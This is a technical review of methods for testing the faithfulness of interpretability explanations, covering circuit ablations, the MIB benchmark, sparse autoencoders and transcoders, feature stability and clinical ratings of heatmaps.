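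The last two choices determine what counts as a good result. The model should keep its performance when everything outside the circuit is damaged and lose it when the circuit is damaged. A researcher can also run the model on an altered sentence and restore the original activations inside the circuit, which should bring the performance back. Unlike the first test, this repair test lets the original information travel along connections outside the circuit, so a circuit could pass with some of its connections missing.

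Miller and colleagues then repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit with different ablation choices. Replacing individual connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole outputs. Ablating at every position in the text also lowered it. The score rose steadily as they included more sentences in the average, and the original study had used only about seven per template.

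Some of these choices should follow from the claim being tested. If researchers claim that particular connections matter at particular positions, they should test those connections at those positions. On the indirect-object circuit, this stricter test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues call this result concerning because the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.

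No replacement value is right in general, because the choice determines which information the ablation removes. Replacing activations with their average over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the correct name. Setting activations to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the components that make the model produce a name.

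The same effect appears in a small model whose mechanism is known because it was compiled from a short program instead of trained. For each character in a string, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries information that the model uses only to locate each character. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with its value from another string changes nothing, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero erases the positions and changes the output, so under that test the connection is part of the circuit.

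An earlier study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer but searched for it with three algorithms that rely on values from other inputs. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues compared the algorithms with the circuit that matched their type of ablation, all three recovered that circuit perfectly. They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task," so a list of example sentences is not enough to define the best circuit.

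Deletion tests on images have a similar weakness, since black patches and attention masking can produce different rankings of heatmaps. But the difficulty with a black patch is mostly that it disturbs the network in unwanted ways. Replacing activations with zeros can do this too, and Wang and colleagues avoided it because it gave noisy results. Even without the noise, researchers would still have to choose between zeros and averages, because the circuit has to do different things under each.

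### Averages and individual sentences

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are only two sentences:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2 | 125% |

The ratio of the averages is 2/2.5, or 80%, so the circuit seems to fall a little short of the model. The average of the ratios is 125%, so it seems to overshoot. The circuit did not come close to matching the model on either sentence. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues also got a substantially higher score by averaging the ratios.

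Miller and colleagues also found a few sentences on which the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers either name. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, both ordinary values, the score is 10,000%. But the less extreme scores also varied widely, and they conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. They recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

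A close match on one sentence is weak evidence that a circuit is faithful. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that a circuit with very few connections can match the model on one input by luck, then match it less closely as researchers add connections that belong in the circuit. Consistent agreement over many sentences is harder to get by luck.

The full model's behaviour can vary between sentences that researchers treat as interchangeable. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences in which one of eight objects changes hands. It failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys", but on 19 of the other 255. With other random samples of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. They counted a success only if the model's next word was the correct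 name, whereas the logit difference compares only two names. If the model tended to continue "gave the keys to" with "the", for example, a test based on the logit difference could miss the problem.

### A shared benchmark

One response to this freedom is to standardise the choices. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each input comes with one fixed altered version, and the standard ablation replaces an activation with its value on that version. Unlike a zero or an average, this replacement is always an activation that the component would produce on a real input.

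The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means that it matches the full one. Suppose that the full network's logit difference is 4, the circuit's is 2, and the altered inputs push the fully ablated network to −4. The benchmark's score is 6/8, or 75%, while the simple percentage that Wang and colleagues used would be 50%. Researchers have also applied this formula to circuits made of features from replacement networks, including Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, whose best scores on the indirect-object task were about 0.3 with 50 features and 0.43 to 0.55 with 200.

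Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted the parts that help a model perform a task, and others wanted every part that affects its performance, including those that make it worse. The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both start from a series of circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the network's connections. If *C*<sub>k</sub> is the circuit that keeps a proportion *k*, then

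CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*<sub>k</sub>) d*k* and CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*<sub>k</sub>)| d*k*,

with *k* running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is better when it is high. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is best at 0. A circuit that leaves out the two heads that lower the correct name's score might outperform the full model, which would raise its CPR but also make its CMD worse.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ranking the connections at random gave a CMD of 0.75, the score expected of circuits that recover nothing until they contain the whole network. The two largest sizes tested are 50% and 100%, so such circuits add 0.50 to the CMD up to the halfway point and another 0.25 along the straight line from there to a perfect score. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, scored 0.03 when it used the benchmark's own type of ablation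 and 0.29 when it used averages to find its circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, because a method does better when it searches under the conditions of the test.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known indirect-object circuit, so that they could check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others, using the AUC. The most literal method, which replaces each connection in turn and records the effect, had the best CMD on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, 0.02, but its AUC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of a random ranking. The two results come from different models, and the researchers ran this method on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that testing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many together.

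In a competition on the benchmark later that year, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best CMD on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task was again 0.02, which leaves little room for improvement. The best CPR was 2.43, which means the winning circuits recovered on average more than twice the full model's preference for the correct name and so do not behave like the model.

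Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise CPR for rewarding this overshoot. They also object that both scores weight all circuit sizes equally, even though circuits are meant to be small. The range from 1% to 2% of the network counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. Their alternative gives more weight to the smallest circuits.

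### Necessary parts and backups

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can support the task when little else is working, but not that the full model depends on the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measure how much performance the model loses when they ablate only the circuit.

Backup heads distort this measurement. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the main name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 0.14. Replacing the outputs of the backups lowered it by 0.74, so ranking heads by this measure would put the backups above the main name movers. The researchers then repeated the experiment while holding samples of the later components at their normal values, which prevented those components from compensating. This time the effect was 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

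Losing the ability to do a task also has an uninteresting explanation, which is that the ablation damaged the model in general. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models and found this to be a serious problem for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. Ablating the circuit for a task reduced accuracy on it by about as much as ablating the circuit for a different task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but less consistent from one example of a task to another. To correct for general damage, Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the average harm to other tasks. If ablating a circuit removes 90% of a model's performance on indirect objects and 80% of its performance on everything else, it scores 0.10. (These percentages are invented.)

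### Choosing between two circuits

Researchers mostly use faithfulness scores to compare circuits, so an imperfect score could still be useful if the better circuit usually scored higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They made many equal-sized variants of published circuits, including the indirect-object one, by swapping some of their parts for others. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new inputs. On most tasks, doing better meant giving the full model's answer more often. On the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a date range, it meant more often giving an end year later than the start year.

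Faithfulness here means how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the model's. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new inputs. The number in brackets is its average deficit, in percentage points.

| Replacement value in the faithfulness test | Indirect object | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Value from another input | 6.1% (2.75) | 4.4% (1.21) |
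| Average | 24.7% (6.27) | 6.2% (1.09) |
| Zero | 19.5% (14.99) | 53.4% (25.52) |

With zeros on the Greater-Than task, faithfulness was no better than tossing a coin.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. To get a circuit's answers on new inputs, Geng and colleagues had to ablate everything outside it, and they always used values from other inputs. The second and third rows therefore compare two kinds of ablation, which Miller and colleagues had already shown to give different results. The first row uses the same kind on both sides and has far fewer reversals, with small deficits. Some reversals are bound to occur, because one measure uses all the probabilities and the other uses only the final answer.

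The reversals were more common among circuits found by automatic methods. On four tasks, again with values from other inputs on both sides, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the unusual inputs that a circuit's parts receive during an ablation. A circuit may score well because it works on those inputs, not because it contains more of the mechanism. When they restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the rankings became correct. They had selected both the cases and the signals, so the experiment supports their explanation but doesn't show how often it applies.

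### From one wording to another

A circuit found on one set of sentences may not describe what the model does with others. In Wang and colleagues' templates, the correct name comes first in some sentences ("Mary and John … John gave") and second in others ("John and Mary … John gave"). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was consistently more faithful when the correct name came second.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, offer a possible reason. They traced a separate circuit for every sentence by working out which signals cause each attention head to attend where it does. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of names. Both groups included the same name mover head, but it received different signals in each. When the correct name came second, four earlier heads marked it as something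 like "second item in a pair", and the name mover used that mark to locate it. That mark cannot identify a correct name that comes first, so in those sentences the model relied on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In another small model, Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead of the order of the names.

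The largest test of whether circuits carry over comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several versions of four tasks, for instance with three people instead of two, or with single letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each version, keeping 5% of the model's connections, and tried it on the others. A circuit transferred if it did about as well on the new version as that version's own circuit, allowing for noise. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of versions:

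| | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All four tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 attempts succeeded, but only 20 of the 42 on the indirect-object task.

A circuit that transfers in only one direction does not necessarily mean that the model uses two unrelated mechanisms. In Llama 3.1, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. This would be expected if adding three numbers requires everything that adding two does, and more. Other failures to transfer are harder to explain. In one task, the model reads a list of boxes and the objects in them, then has to say what a particular box contains. A circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 scored 0.93 on questions about the first box and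 only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit with a good score may contain more than one mechanism. The circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for box questions scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently uses different parts for the two tasks. They then mixed the tasks in equal proportions and looked for a single circuit. The one they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, as good as or better than the separate circuits, and almost all of its connections were in at least one of those circuits. Someone who did not know that the data contained two tasks could easily have mistaken this circuit for a single mechanism.

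Some circuits do carry over to altered inputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a subject-verb agreement circuit that recovered 83% of the effect on the original sentences and 81% to 88% on most altered ones, but failed when an extra adverb came before the verb. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues found in 2024 that the model reused the indirect-object circuit on altered prompts, with some additional connections from the input. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for distinguishing living things from objects transferred well in some cases when either the sentences or the expected completions changed. When both changed, the circuits often failed even though the full model could still do the task.

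Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to produce the next word. They varied only how common the words were. An automatic circuit-finding method returned different connections for rare and common words, but it also did so when they reran it on words of the same frequency. The circuits still worked across all the frequencies. In every model but the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests did distinguish the circuits in those models.

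Running a circuit on new inputs is therefore more informative than counting the connections it shares with another circuit. Rai and colleagues' results support this, since the typical overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical circuits, was almost the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) as for pairs that transferred in only one (0.55).

The result of an ablation test depends on which connections the researcher keeps. Many studies define a circuit by its connections but test it by keeping every outgoing connection from each of its components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections.

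## Testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Wang and colleagues could describe what most heads in the indirect-object circuit do, such as copying a name to the output. Neurons are usually harder to describe, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A reader could therefore learn very little from a circuit made of such neurons, even if it were perfectly faithful.

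Many researchers train a second network to stand in for part of the model, and study that network instead. They design it so that each of its activations, called a feature, will ideally correspond to one concept. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) points out that these features belong to the stand-in, so they are only as trustworthy as the stand-in is faithful. A researcher who explains a model through its features therefore has to show both that the explanation fits the stand-in and that the stand-in computes what the model computes.

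### Two kinds of replacement network

For each word or piece of a word, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds its own output to it. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list, *h*, as a much longer list, *a*, that consists mostly of zeros, and then tries to recover *h* from it:

*a* = φ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

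SAE(*h*) = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>dec</sub> ≈ *h*

The *W*s are tables of learned weights, the *b*s are learned constants, and φ sets negative or small values to zero. The entries of *a* are the features. One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 of them, and an average of about 74 were active at a time in the sixth layer on Ladner and Althoff's test sentences. Training penalises both the error in recovering *h* and the number or strength of active features.

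A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each word separately, and tries to predict the MLP's output:

TC(*h*) = *W*<sub>dec</sub>φ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>) + *b*<sub>dec</sub> ≈ MLP(*h*)

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, while a transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underappreciated how radical the move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was. If a sparse autoencoder's features are interpretable and reproduce the activations, they are a valid description of them. A transcoder, however, can have interpretable features and predict the right output while computing it by a different procedure from the model's.

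Despite that risk, transcoders can be better than sparse autoencoders at finding a model's own features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a testbed where the correct features are known. The transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The paper suggests that having to reproduce what the MLP does keeps the transcoder from learning some convenient but wrong features that a sparse autoencoder can learn.

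A language model labels each feature by summarising passages that activate the feature, for example as "mold growth and health implications". Public catalogues list these labels for many open models. A label describes when a feature is active but doesn't show what the model does with it. Labels for sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also score about as well as labels for those trained on real models.

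### Circuits made of features

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, built their circuits from a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *a*<sup>ℓ′</sup> is the list of features at layer ℓ′, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

*ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> = *W*<sup>1→ℓ</sup>*a*<sup>1</sup> + *W*<sup>2→ℓ</sup>*a*<sup>2</sup> + … + *W*<sup>ℓ→ℓ</sup>*a*<sup>ℓ</sup>.

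"Circuit Tracing" draws a graph for a given prompt, with nodes that include the active features. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contribute 0.6. One graph shows how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for outputting each word's first letter, and these promote "DAG". The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not how the model determined where to move it.

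When the stand-in replaced all of the model's MLPs, the most probable next word matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. (The prompts were fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded those on which the model was wrong or more than 80% confident.) To study one prompt, they therefore measure the stand-in's error at every layer and add it back. If an MLP outputs 5.0 and the stand-in outputs 4.2, they add 0.8.

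The corrected stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, but this match is not evidence of faithfulness because the corrections guarantee it however bad the uncorrected stand-in was. The corrections are also valid only for that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use a more demanding measure, mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the corrected stand-in and the model agree when someone perturbs their activations.

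### Reconstruction and splicing

The simplest check is reconstruction error. Researchers average the squared differences between the output of the sparse autoencoder or transcoder and the activations it is meant to reproduce, then divide by the variance of those activations. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 is no better than always outputting the average activation.

Some errors affect the model's predictions more than others, so researchers also insert the stand-in into the running model and measure how the predictions change. A common score is loss recovered, where loss is a penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the stand-in, and 5.0 with the part it replaces set to zero. The stand-in recovers (5.0 − 3.2)/(5.0 − 3.0), or 90%. If setting the part to zero had raised the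 loss to 13.0 instead, the same stand-in would recover 98%. A score can therefore be high merely because removing the part does great damage.

Other splicing tests compare predictions directly. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) counts how often the most probable next word stays the same, and also measures KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest of its four models, and concludes that a poor stand-in does not explain why a certain kind of circuit did not appear there. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders. The new images kept the composition and object placement and differed mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis.

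Both conclusions rest on behavioural faithfulness alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a stand-in can pass a test of behavioural faithfulness even if its readable parts do not correspond to anything in the original.

Reconstruction and splicing tests can also rank methods differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested a much simpler replacement for an MLP, which keeps only the MLP's most active neurons and corrects the result with a small trained adjustment. On the language model Gemma 3 4B, its reconstruction error was substantially higher than the transcoders', but its KL divergence was lower. They infer that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

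### A toy model with a known mechanism

Olah's note describes a case in which a transcoder gets the right answers in the wrong way. The model to be imitated replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Two units per number do this exactly:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Transcoders trained on random lists found almost exactly these units.

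Olah then made one particular list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training examples. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised *p* and produced *p*:

*p* · ReLU(λ*p*·*x* − *b*).

The original model does not treat *p* specially. The transcoder had memorised *p*, so a researcher reading its features would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised it too.

This happens because of the penalty on active features. The correct method needs three active features for *p*, one for each 1, while the memorised answer needs only one. In Olah's experiments, the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty determined whether features for memorised answers formed.

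The fault can appear when *p* changes slightly, though not on *p* itself. With the invented values λ = 1 and *b* = 2, and no other feature active, the feature's value for *p* is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the correct output begins (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's value also falls to 0.9 and the transcoder's output begins (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The first input affects all three outputs in the transcoder, whereas each output in the model depends only on its own input.

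A table of how much each output responds to a tiny change in each input is called a Jacobian. Olah added a penalty to the training for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's:

‖*J*<sub>MLP</sub> − *J*<sub>TC</sub>‖².

This removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah asks readers to treat the note like early results shared at a lab meeting, and names two complications. A transcoder might match the Jacobian by a trick, using features with large weights that are barely active. In real models, the match also should not be perfect, because concepts spread over many neurons blur the Jacobian.

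The toy model shows that a transcoder can use the wrong mechanism even when it replaces only one step. Still, there is some reason to think that its mechanism cannot differ much from the model's, because each transcoder has to reproduce the model's state after a single layer. Similarly, two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods, but if their memory also has to match after every step, they are probably the same program.

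### Jacobians in real models

Shabalin and Piotrowski made the same comparison on transcoders for real language models. They measured the cosine similarity of the two Jacobians, which is 1 if they are proportional. In the example with *p*, it would be 0.58 for the first three inputs and outputs alone. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3.

Nearly all of this agreement came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose weights closely match those of a single neuron in the model. Using only these features gave the same 0.3, and using only the others gave about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had a million features, but only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. The layer has 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

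These results suggest that the most reliable part of a transcoder is largely a copy of neurons that researchers could have read directly. The remaining features may still be useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. They are unsure whether the model represents those phrases. Their comparison also covers only tiny changes to the input, so it doesn't show whether the transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions.

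### Features under paraphrase

If a feature stands for a concept that the model is using, one might expect it to stay active when someone rewords the sentence. Ladner and Althoff tested this on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In sentences from Wikipedia, they picked the word with the most dictionary senses and looked at the features active on it. They changed the earlier part of the sentence in three ways:

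- minor: replace one word with a synonym
- medium: replace all the content words before the chosen word with synonyms
- major: have a language model rephrase the sentence while keeping the chosen word

They listed the 20 most active features before and after, and measured the overlap as the number of features the lists share divided by the number of different features across the two lists. If two lists of 20 share 10 features, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the overlap in the worst layer of each model.

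| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
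| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.05 means only about 2 of the 20 features remained. Ladner and Althoff emphasise drops of 73% and 95%, but these come from GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the least stable of the nine. Averaged over layers, the overlaps ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 for minor changes and from 0.13 to 0.54 for major ones.

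These overlaps also describe points found by a search, not the paraphrases themselves. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for each paraphrase, took the smallest box that contained them all, and searched it for the point that changed the features most. If one paraphrase gives the activations (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which perhaps no sentence produces. Their most striking example starts from a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. They found a point in the box at which all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight, so someone screening requests by their features might have let this one through. But the search was designed to find such a point, and an actual paraphrase, such as one that replaces "someone" with "somebody", may not have the same effect.

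### A certified limit on the error

As with heatmaps, stability alone does not show that a stand-in is faithful, so Ladner and Althoff measured its error separately. They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model if, for every point *h* in the box, no number in its output is wrong by more than δ:

|*h* − SAE(*h*)| ≤ δ for a sparse autoencoder

|MLP(*h*) − TC(*h*)| ≤ δ for a transcoder

A program cannot test every point in a box, but it can calculate limits on the error that hold for all of them. Suppose that *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the model computes 2*x* and the stand-in computes 1.8*x*. The error is 0.2*x*, so it is at most 0.22. If the program instead bounded the two outputs separately, it would find that 2*x* is at most 2.2 and 1.8*x* is at least 1.62, and could guarantee only that the error is at most 0.58. Ladner and Althoff's program tracks the difference between the two networks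 for this reason. With thousands of features, its limits can still be far above the true maximum, so they also searched for the largest error they could find, which gives a lower limit on the true maximum.

The limit was fairly small in GPT-2's early layers. At layer 1, the sparse autoencoder's error was certified to be below 1 on average, about as much as the paraphrases changed the model's own activations. In later layers, both the certified limit and the largest error found were higher, so weakness in the method does not fully explain the higher limit.

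Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on its possible errors across the whole box. The certified limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. Accuracy on ordinary sentences also fell somewhat. The limit was still loose. With the default training settings, its median was about 50, although the box for a typical sentence extended less than 1 from its centre in any direction. Among the top 20 features, the program could identify only 2 or 3 that were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

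Some of this instability may come from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should show different features when the model computes something different. Unstable features are therefore evidence against a stand-in only where the model's computation has stayed the same, which an unchanged prediction does not guarantee.

### Interventions on features

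Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing a feature and observing how the original model's output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which researchers suppress a feature for Texas and substitute one for California, and the model answers "Sacramento". The features come from the transcoder, but the effect is on the model's own output. Ameisen and colleagues ran such experiments to check their graphs and found the results generally consistent with the graphs' predictions, with some deviations.

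Researchers have to choose which of thousands of features to intervene on, and they commonly rank them by how strongly their activations are associated with a behaviour in ordinary text. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved that, in general, such a ranking does not determine the effect of changing a feature.

In one example, two activations are always equal in ordinary data, and the output depends only on the second. Both are perfectly correlated with the output in that data, which cannot reveal that changing the first has no effect because the two never differ. An intervention can produce combinations of activations that ordinary text does not, and observing the model on ordinary text does not determine how it responds to them.

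Access to the model's weights supplies the missing information. If Δ is the change that an intervention makes to the activations *H*, and ∇*F* is the sensitivity of the output to each activation, the predicted effect is the average of their product over many prompts:

α = E[Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*)].

If an intervention lowers an activation by 2 and the output's sensitivity to it is 0.1, the prediction is a change of −0.2.

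Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one based on correlation, using sparse autoencoders for four language models and eleven tasks. For example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed this probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403. Across single-feature ablations that had any effect, the sensitivity-based method correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the correlation-based method.

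The second range is lower than the 50% expected from a coin toss, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their correlation-based method used only the last word of the prompt, where many of the features were never active, so it predicted no change for them. But for every model and task, ablating sets of features chosen by predicted effect changed the output more than ablating sets chosen by correlation.

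The sensitivity-based prediction is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most of them. They also caution that a correct prediction establishes only the effect of one specified intervention, not that the feature is necessary for the behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it.

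## What doctors' judgement and performance can show

Guo and colleagues judged each feature by how changing it affected the model's output, without relying on anyone's opinion of the feature. Clinical researchers often instead ask doctors to rate heatmaps, mark the regions that a heatmap should highlight, or diagnose cases with and without an explanation. The two fields disagree about what these responses can show.

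### Ratings, labels and user performance

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that none of these responses measures faithfulness. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and so would not need the explanation. A doctor's rating therefore shows only how convincing the explanation is.

Expert markings record what a person thinks the model should have used, and they help least with wrong outputs, which most need explaining. For example, if a classifier diagnoses pneumonia in a healthy patient because of a marker in the corner of the X-ray, a radiologist has no diseased region to mark.

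An unfaithful explanation can improve users' performance, even though performance looks like a more objective measure because researchers can count correct diagnoses. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that explains its output by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, so they distrust the wrong outputs and make fewer mistakes.

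Suppose that the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, that its heatmaps highlight words in exactly those 80 cases, and that a user working alone gets 70% of cases right. A user who accepts every output with highlighted words, and works out the other 20 cases alone, gets 80 + 14 = 94 right. The heatmaps help because they distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, even though none of them shows what the system used.

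If doctors perform better when they see a model's explanations, this shows only that the explanations tend to look more plausible when the model is right. Even a small correlation of this kind can help users, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

Forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, is harder to dismiss as evidence of faithfulness than people's judgements of an explanation. Participants see an input and its explanation and guess the model's output, and researchers compare the guesses with what the model produced. Jacovi and Goldberg include forward simulation among the tests based on the model assumption.

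A comparison of doctors' answers with a model's outputs has to include the model's mistakes. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, a doctor who ignores the explanations and gives the correct diagnosis every time will match it in those 80. Matching it in many of the other 20 would be evidence that the explanations carry information about the model. That evidence would still be only about the model's outputs, not the steps behind them.

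### The case for dropping plausibility

Jin and colleagues' clinical guidelines kept plausibility as a possible signal of the model's mistakes. But in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, revised in 2025, they recommend against selecting or optimising explanation methods for plausibility. They argue that it is a bad target even assuming the methods are already reasonably faithful.

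Jin and colleagues worry mainly about misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. A developer who picks the method with the most plausible heatmaps also gets more plausible heatmaps for wrong predictions. They checked this on the 16 heatmap methods from their glioma study, using 370 test results from five networks. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations.

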